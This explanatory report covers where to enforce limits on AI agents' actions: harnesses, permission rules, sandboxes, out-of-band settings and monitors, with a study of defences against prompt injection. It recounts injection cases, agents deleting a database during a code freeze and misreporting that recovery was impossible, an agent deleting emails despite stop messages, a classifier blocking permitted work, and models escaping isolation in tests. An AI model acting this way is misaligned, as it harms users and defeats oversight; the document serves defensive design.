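# Where to set the limits on an AI agent's actions, and how its actions are approved and released

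## How an agent's proposed action becomes a real one

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop until a task is done. A tool is any operation a programmer has made available to the model, such as searching the web, reading a file, sending an email or making a payment. Many tool calls only fetch information. Others have an effect, meaning a change in the world such as a sent message, a payment or a deleted file. Some effects can't be undone. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to decide which actions it may take alone and which need approval, which is a person's decision to let a proposed action take effect.

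A small online shop might use a support agent to read customers' emails, look up orders, write replies and issue refunds. The agent may issue refunds of up to €50 on its own, but a member of staff must approve larger ones. The agent works for the shop, not for the customers who write to it, so the shop is its user.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that a €30 lamp arrived broken. The shop's programmer has described each tool in a short schema that gives its name, a sentence on what it does, and the inputs it takes. The model receives these descriptions as text along with the email. Its output then contains a tool call, which is a passage in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool, say `issue_refund`, and its arguments, in this case an order number and the amount 30.

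At this point no money has moved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its guide *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own." An ordinary program reads the function's name and arguments from the model's output, runs the function (here a request to the payment provider) and sends the result back to the model as more text. The model may then produce another call, perhaps to send the customer a reply, and the program repeats these steps. The loop ends when a response contains no call. *Function calling*, the equivalent guide from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes the same cycle and lists refunds for a lost order among the tools a developer might offer. It also advises developers not to make the model fill in what the program already knows. For example, if the customer has picked the order from a menu, the program can supply the order number itself so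 that the model can't get it wrong.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop as two formulas:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

$$(E_t, obs_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t)$$

In the upper formula, the model *f* produces an action *a* at step *t* from the user's request *p*, the record *Tr* of earlier actions and their results, and the agent's memory *M*. In the lower formula, the action is carried out in the environment *E* (the order database, the shop's bank balance), which changes and returns an observation, *obs*. For a tool call, only this second step changes anything in the shop. Between the two steps, a program holds text describing a payment but has not yet made the payment. A control that must work regardless of what the model writes has to act during that interval. The enforcement point is the place, in the program around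 the model or in the service it calls, where software allows, blocks or holds a proposed action.

OpenAI's *Functions* describes a set-up in which a session that needs a function result lists the pending call as a required action and continues only after the developer's code has sent a result back. If the connection drops after the function may have run but before the result has been saved, the guide advises the developer to check what happened before running it again. Without that check, a refund function could pay the customer twice.

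Developers don't get this chance with every tool. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and it says the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's program sees the call. The shop does get this chance with refunds, because its own code pays them.

### Harness and context

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It carries out, blocks or holds the tool calls that the model proposes. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that the word has no settled definition. They use it for the whole software layer between the model and its environment, which they divide into eight components. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires a harness to have a loop, a tool interface, some management of what the model reads, and control mechanisms. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*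 uses the word more narrowly, for the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to the right infrastructure. For the purposes of this report, the three definitions differ mostly in how much software they include, and in all of them the harness is software separate from the model.

The context is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. For the support agent, that includes the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's email, the order record and the results of earlier calls. On long jobs, the text outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the harness has to summarise or drop some of it.

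Siu and colleagues treat each of these pieces of text as an input with its own provenance, a record of where it came from and what influenced it. They separate authenticated sources (a logged-in user, a system process) from unauthenticated ones (a web page, an outside file). Security engineers also use the term "taint" for a mark on data that came from, or was influenced by, an untrusted source. A harness can keep such records, but the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of text.

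### Sandboxes and permission rules

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and processes the agent's code can reach. A permission rule is a stored setting that determines whether a given kind of tool call may run, must wait for a person's approval, or is blocked. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for the coding agent Codex, the sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. On a programmer's own machine, Codex by default can write only inside the current project and has no network access. In its usual preset, it must ask before going beyond either limit.

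Sandboxing and approval policies can each fail while the other holds. Gertler and colleagues point out that a properly isolated process can still destroy work inside the area it may write to, and that a cautious approval policy cannot contain a process that has already left its sandbox. In the shop, a sandbox could keep the support agent's code away from everything except the mail server and the payment provider, but a mistaken refund of €5,000 would still go through unless a rule about refund amounts caught it.

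Limits on an agent's actions also depend on keeping credentials away from its code. If the code can read the key to the payment account, it can pay without going through the refund tool and bypass the rule about amounts. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which Anthropic keeps such credentials out of the sandbox where the model's code runs. For custom tools, a separate proxy fetches the credentials from a vault and makes the call.

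Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three kinds of permission rules: deny, ask and allow. According to Anthropic, the program checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A broad deny rule therefore blocks a command even if a narrower rule allows it. An allow rule lets every matching action run without another prompt, and people often create one in passing by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" when the program asks about a command.

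Anthropic describes a longer, six-step path for the toolkit used to build other agents on the same software. A tool call first goes through any hooks, which are small checks the developer has written, then the deny rules, the ask rules, the session's general permission mode and the allow rules. If none of these decides whether to allow the call, it goes to a callback, a function in the developer's application that can ask a person.

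The shop could enforce its €50 refund limit with a hook that checks the amount. For the €30 lamp, the hook returns "allow", and the refund runs because no deny or ask rule matches. For a €300 coffee machine, the hook passes the call along, and if no other step settles it, the callback shows it to a member of staff, who approves or rejects it. A hook's "allow" does not override a deny rule, so the owner could still use one to block every refund, for example during a dispute with the payment provider.

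An instruction to the model such as "never refund more than €50 without asking" is an in-band setting, which holds only if a model reads and follows it. The comparison in the hook can be an out-of-band setting, which nothing the model reads or writes can change. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

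### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, written to make it act for someone other than its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls it a kind of social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model through the conversation. The standard example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview.

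David C's title makes a comparison with an old attack on databases, in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to stop this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that no similar fix is available for language models, because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no inherent division between instructions and data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the vulnerability completely, and he advises reducing the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do.

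Models have got better at ignoring crude prompt injections, but the injections have also become more sophisticated. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a malicious email, disguised as routine office correspondence, that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack worked in half of the trials with one particular user request.

An agent can't defend itself by ignoring every instruction it finds in an email, because acting on requests like "please refund my broken lamp" is its job. Siu and colleagues object on similar grounds to definitions that count every prompt inside a data input as an attack. In their account, the same action can be legitimate or a violation, depending on whose instruction led to it and what task it serves.

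### Four ways to a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and an attacker is only one of them.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Such cases are hard to spot because nothing in them looks hostile.

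An agent may make an honest mistake about what its action will affect. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that assumes a resource is a test copy when other people are using it. Similarly, the support agent might refund the wrong customer if two are called Jansen.

When the cause is prompt injection, the instruction comes from outside. For example, an agent opens a file containing an instruction to send the project's secret keys to a web address "for validation", and it sends them.

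The remaining possibility is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. A support agent might, for example, come to seek high customer-satisfaction scores for their own sake and pay refunds the shop did not owe. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing misalignment in practice. Gertler and colleagues recount from OpenAI's own report that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised third-party systems. The evaluations lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's released products, and it is debatable whether the models had a goal of their own in Anthropic's sense. Still, it would be unwise to design a refund system as if misalignment were only theoretical.

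The cause of an agent's action matters fairly little at the enforcement point, because Anthropic's engineers give blocking the action as the defence for all four causes. A check that blocks a €5,000 refund works whether the agent was overeager, confused, deceived or misaligned.

### The email about €500

The support agent opens an email from a customer who says that a parcel never arrived and asks for €320 back. The email also says that a new shop policy lets the support desk refund up to €500 directly, but the shop has no such policy. The agent has no good way to tell whether the customer is lying, which would make this prompt injection, or has misread a notice on another shop's website.

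OpenAI describes almost the same situation with a human employee in place of the agent. A company gives its support staff rules about refunds but expects some customers to mislead them, so it also uses deterministic systems (ordinary programs with fixed rules) to limit how much any customer can get back. The shop needs a similar arrangement, and the email raises three questions about it.

If the shop's €50 refund limit is only in the model's instructions, it sits in the same context as the customer's €500, and the outcome depends on which figure the model follows. If the limit is in the code that pays refunds, the email can still lead the model to propose €320, but the limit remains €50.

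A member of staff could decide on the €320 refund while the agent waits, which is immediate approval. With deferred release, the agent could prepare the refund in full and leave it for someone to review with the others in the afternoon. For refunds below the limit, the shop uses automatic release, where a rule or a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) releases the payment without a person's decision.

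A limit on the refund amount leaves open whether an agent should issue a refund without approval when a stranger's email prompted it. If the customer had asked for €45, which is under the limit, the rule would have let the refund through without the false claim about the policy. The person receiving the money would still have been the one who named the sum and supplied the reason for paying it.

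## What makes a setting out-of-band

The terms "in-band" and "out-of-band" come from telephone networks. For much of the twentieth century, long-distance exchanges in the United States controlled calls with tones that travelled on the same line as the callers' voices. A steady tone of 2,600 hertz marked a line as idle, and other tones carried the number to dial. The equipment responded to the right tone wherever it came from. In the 1960s and 1970s, hobbyists played these tones into their telephones to make free long-distance calls.

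From the 1970s, telephone companies moved the control signals to separate data links that a caller's handset couldn't reach. Callers could still play the old tones, but the exchange no longer acted on them. The change did not stop anyone who had access to the data links.

An agent's context is like the old voice line because it carries both the shop's instructions and its customers' emails. The limits on the agent can be kept outside the context, where a persuasive email can't change them.

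### The definition and its three questions

An out-of-band setting is a limit that the enforcement point reads and that neither text in the context nor the model's output can change. The context includes the user's messages and the shop's instructions as well as emails and web pages. The model's output includes every tool call, so a limit is not out-of-band if the agent can change it by editing a file. Whether the agent can do that depends on its tools. An agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds may be unable to edit a file on the shop's server, but it may be able to if it can also run commands there.

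Three questions test whether a setting qualifies:

- Who can write the value? The answer has to include the agent's own tools and anyone whose files the program loads.
- What reads the value? A program compares two numbers the same way every time, whereas a model interprets text.
- What applies when the value is missing? If someone deletes the file, the default becomes the limit, and whoever chose the default has set it.

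People may call a setting safe because it is not in the prompt, because the agent can't change it, or because someone trusted wrote it. These are separate properties, and the settings in the cases below have some but not all of them.

| Setting | Outside the prompt? | Safe from the agent's edits? | Trusted author? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Usually | Yes | In-band |
| User's chat message granting permission | No | Usually | Yes | In-band |
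| Settings file the agent can edit | Yes | No | Only at first | Not out-of-band until something else controls the agent's writes |
| Configuration file from a downloaded repository | Yes | Depends on the harness | Unknown | Can be out-of-band, but should only tighten limits until the user trusts it |
| Mode switch the user presses | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't operate the interface | Yes | Out-of-band |
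| Rule the agent drafts and the user accepts | Yes | Yes, if the harness protects the stored rule | Yes, if the user saw the exact rule | Out-of-band once accepted |

### System prompts and chat messages

A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before the conversation. The shop's owner writes it, and the support agent normally has no tool to change it, but it is still in-band because only the model reads it. Moving the same sentence into a file makes no difference if the harness copies that file into the context, as Claude Code does with a project's `CLAUDE.md`.

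Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, separates four layers of control: instructions, which he classes as advisory, and permission rules, sandboxing and isolation by the operating system, which he classes as enforced. He considers the most persistent error in current practice to be the belief that an instruction in a project file constrains an agent. An organisation that puts its standards in `CLAUDE.md`, he says, has documented an intention.

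A permission given in chat is in-band, however reliably models read such messages, because it exists only as text in the context and a model has to work out what it covers. If a member of staff types "you can refund this customer €320", the shop has in a sense approved the refund, but a model still has to interpret the message. Claude Code keeps its permission modes, which set what the agent may do without asking, outside the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, asking in chat for a different mode doesn't work.

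Restrictions stated in chat are a harder case, because Claude Code acts on them at the enforcement point. In its auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most actions that could have an effect. If the user has written "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to the shared server, even where the default rules would allow them. The restriction holds until the user lifts it, even if the agent judges that some condition has been met. But the program never stores the restriction as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the transcript at each check, so the restriction can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee. A limit applied at the enforcement point is therefore still in-band if the enforcement point gets it from the conversation.

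### A settings file the agent can edit

A settings file is outside the prompt, and a program reads it. But coding agents routinely edit files, and they commonly run under the user's own account, so the operating system lets them write wherever the user can. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* explains that Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits, including edits to permissions, without a restart. If nothing controlled those writes, an agent could widen its own permissions and use them in the same session.

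Claude Code applies stricter write rules to a list of files and folders called protected paths. The list covers the `.claude` folder, which holds project settings, Git's configuration, the scripts that run when a command line opens, and the configuration of several editors and package managers. An allow rule in a settings file can't approve writes to these paths in advance, because the program checks for protected paths before it applies those rules.

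What happens next depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, and in the mode that accepts ordinary file edits, the program asks the user. The `dontAsk` mode, meant for scripts, denies the write. The `bypassPermissions` mode, meant for isolated machines, allows it. When the program asks about a write to `.claude`, one of the answers is "Yes, and allow Claude to edit its own settings for this session", which lets the agent change the project's settings until the session ends.

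In auto mode, the classifier decides. This matters more now because, according to a later edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283, whatever the user's plan. By a strict reading of the definition, Claude Code's settings files are not out-of-band in this mode, since the agent's output can change them if a second model agrees. The classifier is a better barrier than a sentence in the prompt. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but the program withholds the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so an instruction planted there can't reach it directly. The classifier is still a model exercising judgement, so a user who wants a firmer boundary can start the session with the `--restricted` flag, which prevents it from approving writes to protected paths.

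PegasusAI Studio, a web platform on which scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared machines, protects a much larger area. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) report in *Pegasus AI Studio* that agents may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but must always get the user's confirmation before writing anywhere else in the home directory. They require confirmation because an unprompted write to a shell profile or to the agent's own configuration could change the agent's permissions.

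Every agent on the platform runs with its user's identity and privileges, which makes its actions easy to attribute. But it also means that ordinary file permissions can't keep the agent away from its own settings, so the platform has to rely on confirmation instead. If the platform protects everything outside two folders, nobody has to maintain a list of sensitive files and extend it whenever a new tool stores its configuration somewhere new. However, this leads to more confirmation requests for harmless files.

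Thareja and colleagues say they learned this rule from running the system. Their evidence for the approval controls is a case study in which an agent repaired and resubmitted a failed computation with the user's approval. The case study shows the controls in normal use but doesn't test them against an agent that tries to change its own permissions.

### Configuration from a downloaded repository

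A repository is a project's folder of code together with its history. Many repositories now include settings for coding agents, so that everyone on a team works under the same rules. When a programmer downloads a stranger's repository, the stranger's settings come with it. The harness reads them as settings, and if it also stops the agent from editing them, they meet the definition of out-of-band even though their author is unknown. As with the telephone companies' data links, how far a separate channel can be trusted depends on who can write to it.

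A harness can apply restrictions from such a file immediately, because at worst they obstruct the agent's work. It should not apply anything that grants permission until the user decides to trust the source. Anthropic handles permission rules in Claude Code this way. Deny and ask rules from a repository apply immediately, but allow rules and requests for access to more folders take effect only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them.

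Claude Code keeps a user's personal settings for a project in `.claude/settings.local.json` and ordinarily applies the allow rules there without waiting for the user to trust the folder. If Git is tracking that file, however, it may have come with the repository, so Claude Code applies those rules only after the user trusts the folder.

Even when the user has trusted a folder, the repository's settings can't start a session in `auto` or `bypassPermissions`, the two modes that remove most questions to the user. The user or the organisation has to choose those modes elsewhere. The restriction on `bypassPermissions`, the riskier of the two, is fairly recent. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.257, the mode took effect from any settings file. A guide written a few months before that release could therefore be out of date.

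Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from Mistral AI, asks the user to decide whether to trust a project's configuration as a whole. According to the company's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, Vibe ignores a project's tool permissions, connections to outside services and written instructions until the user trusts the folder. The trust dialog lists the files it has found but doesn't analyse them, so the user still has to read them. Vibe records trust by folder, and Mistral AI advises reviewing the configuration again whenever it changes.

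This is simpler to understand than Claude Code's division, but it means Vibe also ignores any useful restrictions a team has put in its repository until the user agrees. Vibe doesn't ask before loading configuration from folders the user adds with `--add-dir`. In scripted runs it never shows the dialog, so whoever writes the script must grant trust with a flag.

### Whose value applies

Several people may set the same value, so a harness needs an order of precedence. Anthropic gives Claude Code five levels, from highest to lowest:

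1. managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its members
2. settings passed on the command line for one session
3. the user's personal settings for one project
4. the project's shared settings, which travel with the repository
5. the user's settings for all projects

A repository's settings file therefore overrides the user's general settings, which is useful when a team wants everyone to use the same model. It can be a problem when the repository belongs to a stranger. For example, if a user turns off hooks (small scripts that run around tool calls) in the general settings file, the repository's file can turn them back on. Anthropic suggests turning hooks off on the command line before a scripted run in someone else's repository, because command-line settings override both files.

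Permission rules are safer because Claude Code combines the lists from all levels, and a deny rule at any level beats an allow rule at any other. A user can block something the project allows, and vice versa. Some other security settings work the same way. For instance, any file can turn on the block against reading outside the working folders, even if the organisation's file has it turned off. It matters much less who wrote a particular file when every level can tighten a limit and none can loosen another's.

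Anthropic gives an example of a managed file that an organisation can use to turn off `bypassPermissions` and make Claude Code ignore permission rules from user, project and local files. Soldani calls managed policy the only one of these controls that a user cannot unset. Anthropic says that if there are no managed settings and the user hasn't signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan, an add-on installed in Claude Code can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block. In that set-up, the add-on's author is one of the people who can write the value.

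### Mode switches and rules the agent drafts

A user of Claude Code can change the permission mode at any point in a conversation by pressing Shift+Tab in the terminal. The setting is out-of-band because the keypress goes to the program and changes a value that the program reads, even though it happens on the same screen and may look like another message to the agent. If the classifier is checking an action when the mode changes, the program discards any verdict that the new mode wouldn't have required.

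The switch stays out-of-band only while the agent can't operate it. Anthropic says that, by default, the classifier blocks the agent's attempts to control Claude Code's own interface and counts them as the agent changing its own permissions. A user also can't switch to `bypassPermissions`, the riskiest mode, in a session that began without it enabled.

An out-of-band switch can also hand decisions to something less predictable. A user who presses the key to enter auto mode chooses the mode, but a model then evaluates many of the actions. Users can tell who controls a setting from where it is kept, but not whether its value is wise.

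When an agent drafts a rule and the user accepts it, both are its authors. Suppose a coding agent wants to run a project's tests with `npm test`. Claude Code prompts the user, and one of the answers is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The agent's proposed command determined what the rule covers, and the asterisk extends it to any options the agent adds to that command later. The user's answer puts the rule into force, and the program then stores it as an allow rule.

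Such a rule becomes out-of-band when the user accepts it, provided the stored rule is the one the user saw. Anthropic says that Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. If the user approves several commands joined together, the program saves separate rules for the parts that need approval, up to five. A rule would not be out-of-band if the agent chose it after the user had agreed only to a description, for example if the agent wrote "I'll adjust the settings so the tests run smoothly", the user replied "fine", and the agent then edited the settings file.

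### When no value is set

Docker Agent, a tool from the software company Docker, runs agents that other people have written and published. Each session has a safety mode, which decides what happens to a tool call that no permission rule covers. According to Docker's *Permissions*, the program first checks the user's command line and settings for a mode. If it finds none, it uses the one declared by the agent's author. If neither the user nor the author has set a mode, read-only tools may run and all others need confirmation.

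Under this order, an author's choice can never override a user's, which is a sound rule. But many users will not have set a mode, and an author may declare `autonomous`, which runs every call without asking the user unless another rule or check stops it. A new user who downloads such an agent gets whatever limits the author chose, if any. Docker warns about this and advises users to review the agent's configuration or set their own mode.

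A value can also go missing because of a typing error. Claude Code's settings files use a strict format in which one stray comma makes the file invalid. In an interactive session, the program reports the error and lets the user fix it. In a scripted run, it skips the invalid file without showing a dialog and uses the others, so any deny rules in the skipped file no longer apply. The program treats an organisation's managed settings more cautiously. If some entries are invalid, it still enforces the others, and certain settings fall back to a stricter value until someone repairs them.

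A repository's request for auto mode can affect a session even when Claude Code ignores it. Anthropic says that Claude Code then uses the built-in starting mode instead of the one in the user's general settings. A user who needs Manual mode for a particular session can ensure it with a command-line flag.

Other products treat a missing answer as a refusal. When Mistral Vibe runs from a script with nobody present to approve its calls, it denies every call that needs approval unless the script's author has turned on automatic approval. PegasusAI Studio does the same with a privacy setting. It records the text of conversations only for users who have agreed, and not when it can't read a user's choice.

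### Where the €50 limit belongs

The shop's refund limit isn't out-of-band if it is in the system prompt. Putting it in a policy document that the agent looks up before each refund is no better, because the figure enters the context when the agent reads it, and only the model applies it.

The programmer might instead add a `limit` field to the refund tool and have the code check the amount against it. But if the model fills in both the limit and the amount, an email that leads it to propose €320 can also lead it to enter a limit of €500. Storing the limit in a file called `refund-limits.json` would solve that problem, unless the file is in the folder where the agent saves its draft replies and the agent's tools can overwrite it.

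The limit belongs in the configuration of the service that pays refunds. That service should run under an account the agent can't use, and only the owner should be able to change the limit, through an administration page. The refund code reads the limit before every payment. If the limit is missing or isn't a number, the code holds all refunds for a member of staff.

With that arrangement, the €320 request goes to a staff member, whatever the email says about shop policy. If the owner wants to allow €80 refunds in December, she changes the limit on the administration page. If she only told the agent in chat, it would propose larger refunds, but the code would still hold everything above €50.

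## The case for keeping limits outside the model's context

Enforcing the refund limit in the payment service takes more work than adding a sentence to the system prompt. The shop's programmer has to write the check, give the service its own account and build the page where the owner changes the figure. The argument for doing that work has four premises:

1. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
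2. An agent can lose an instruction in its context, give other text more weight, or misread it.
3. A limit that matters must hold when the model is wrong.
4. A check outside the model can hold then.

Together they imply that a limit belongs outside the context if its owner can't accept even a rare breach. The shop can leave "be polite" in the prompt because it can tolerate one curt reply in a hundred, but its refund limit belongs outside because it can't tolerate one refund in a hundred going out at €5,000.

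David C bases his argument for the first premise on how models work, but researchers have also measured the problem. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites Zverev and colleagues, who devised a formal measure of the separation and found that the models they evaluated did poorly on it. It also cites Nasr and colleagues, who got past 12 recent defences, most of them with a success rate above 90%, although the defences' developers had mostly reported rates near zero.

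### Two instructions that did not hold

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software startup community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reproduces his post of 18 July, which says that Replit deleted the company's entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown". A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the software.

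The deletion removed 1,206 records on executives, according to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*. The agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation describes a rollback that also reverses database changes.

Lemkin's posts are first-hand evidence that the agent deleted the database during a freeze he had declared, but they don't establish why. The agent called the deletion a catastrophic error of judgement and rated its severity at 95 out of 100, but the same model was also wrong about the rollback. It may have given the freeze too little weight, or the freeze may no longer have been in its context. In either case, nothing outside the model stopped the deletion.

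The second incident has a more specific explanation, though it also comes from the user. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete in her email inbox, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the step in which a harness condenses a context that has grown too long, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process. Willison (2026) reproduces her account on his blog.

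A screenshot shows that the agent then ran commands to move old emails to the trash while Yue typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is more cautious. It says the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails, and it attributes the explanation about compaction to Yue. She wasn't certain of the whole cause herself. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files and may have missed one. If she did, that instruction may have competed with her request to wait. Compaction and a missed instruction both fit the second premise.

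Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were also in-band, so they could work only if the harness passed them to the model and the model acted on them. Ending the program on the computer required neither. If the mail service had given the agent read-only access, losing the instruction would not have put her emails at risk.

### A prohibition that the user never gave

Misreading can also make an agent too restrictive. The blog post *Permission for this action was denied by the Claude Code auto mode* (claudehowto, 2026) relays a bug report from a Claude Code user. When the program summarizes a conversation, it gives the model an instruction not to call any tools while writing the summary. The user reported that, in long sessions with two different Claude models, the classifier in auto mode later mistook this instruction for a prohibition from the user and blocked legitimate tool calls.

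This report is weaker evidence than the other two. The blogger checked the version of Claude Code on his own machine and how its settings were arranged, but he doesn't report reproducing the fault, and he says public information doesn't establish which sentence the classifier interpreted as which rule. The user's diagnosis is plausible, because the classifier rereads the transcript for the user's restrictions at each check, but unconfirmed.

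Anthropic has dealt with a similar confusion about permission in Claude Code. According to the release notes for version 2.1.205, notices from background tasks now state that no human input has occurred. The change is meant to stop Claude Code from acting on approvals that appear in the transcript but that no person gave.

Wrongly blocking an action does less harm than deleting a database, but it still keeps the user from doing the work. A stored deny rule avoids this particular mistake because the program doesn't derive the rule from the conversation.

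### The reference monitor

Computer scientists faced a similar problem when many people began to share one computer. The operating system could not assume that every program on the machine was harmless, so it needed a way to control programs that it did not trust. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force in 1972, described a solution called the reference monitor. It is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource against a record of what that program may do. It has to meet three requirements:

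- It is always invoked, so no route to the resource goes around it.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs under its control can't change it or its rules.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The shop's refund check can meet all three conditions. The payment service runs it before every payment, and the agent has no key that would let it pay another way. Only the owner can change the limit. The check compares two numbers, so a programmer can read all of it in a minute.

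A classifier doesn't meet the third requirement, even if the harness consults it before every action, because nobody can read through a large language model and confirm how it will judge each possible case. Some fixed rules fall short too. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule about a command covers the form in which the agent usually writes the command and isn't a security boundary around the program it runs. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides, lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that such a deny rule means the agent can never delete a user's files. A deny rule that names a whole tool is more thorough, because Claude Code removes the tool from the model's context.

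According to Aljumaily and colleagues, an owner who relies on a warning in the prompt has to believe that the model is unlikely to obey an attacker. If the owner uses a monitor instead, they have to believe that the policy is right and that the code applies it correctly, but a programmer can inspect both the policy and the code.

The guarantee has a simple form. Let *A* be the set of actions that the monitor allows and *H(a)* the harm that an action *a* does. Whatever the model proposes, the harm from one action can't exceed

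$$\max_{a \in A} H(a).$$

The shop's agent can refund at most €50 without a staff member's approval. However, the formula covers only one action. An agent that issues a thousand wrongful €50 refunds costs the shop €50,000 without breaking the limit, so the shop also needs a daily limit on total refunds.

### A comparison of thirteen tasks

Aljumaily and colleagues tested limits inside and outside the model's context in the same environment, which has 13 tasks and 12 tools. The tasks and data are synthetic, and the tools are harmless simulations. Five tools only read or list material such as web pages, emails and database records. The other seven send emails, post data to web addresses, write files, delete files, change configurations, run commands and adjust the target value of an industrial control.

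In each attack, something the agent reads contains a prompt injection. A separate program, called the oracle, then checks the calls that took effect and counts the attack as a success if any of them differs from what the user's request authorised. The oracle does not rely on the defence under test. Harm is scored from 0 to 10 according to the tool: 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email, 9 for adjusting an industrial control, and 10 for sending out confidential data.

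They built four monitors of increasing strictness:

- A tool allow-list checks only which tool the agent wants to use.
- Naive argument checks also compare the details of the call, such as an email's recipient, with the policy.
- Hardened argument checks do the same but allow for different ways of writing the same detail.
- Task-bound capabilities allow only the actions that the user's task needs, with an added rule about where confidential data may go.

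The hardened checks exist because an attacker can often write one harmful call in several forms, and a simple comparison may recognise only some of them. The paper tests 33 variants that would achieve the attacker's goal and counts how many each monitor would let through on its own. The allow-list let through 27, the naive checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound capabilities 1. These counts come from running the monitors' code, so they don't rely on assumptions about how models behave, though they do depend on which variants the paper includes.

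An ordinary test could miss the difference between the naive and hardened checks. In the paper's simulation, both stopped the same share of attacks when the attacker didn't vary the form of the call. When the attacker varied it over up to 25 attempts, the naive checks failed in 85% of campaigns and the hardened ones in 31%.

### Results with real models

The tasks were then run with two small open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The names give each model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Each combination of model and defence went through 156 episodes with an attack and 78 without one.

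Besides the four monitors, they tested a warning in the prompt, spotlighting (marking untrusted text so the model can recognise it) and a detector (the same model prompted to look for injections). The table gives the share of attack episodes in which the model proposed the attacker's call and the share in which the attacker succeeded.

| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: achieved | 7B: proposed | 7B: achieved |
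|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool allow-list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound capabilities | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
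| Capabilities, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%.

All the successful attacks were on one task, in which the user asked for a report on the status of a pressure reading and the injected text made the agent write a false one. The monitor allowed the report because the task required one. The monitor therefore determined which attack could succeed, but how often it succeeded depended on the model. Each task had 12 attack episodes, and the smaller model wrote the false report in two of them and the larger model in all 12.

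The monitor alone didn't always have the lowest rate of successful attacks. On the larger model, its rate was 8%, while the detector's was zero. The monitor's advantage is that its owner can state beforehand which actions it will let through.

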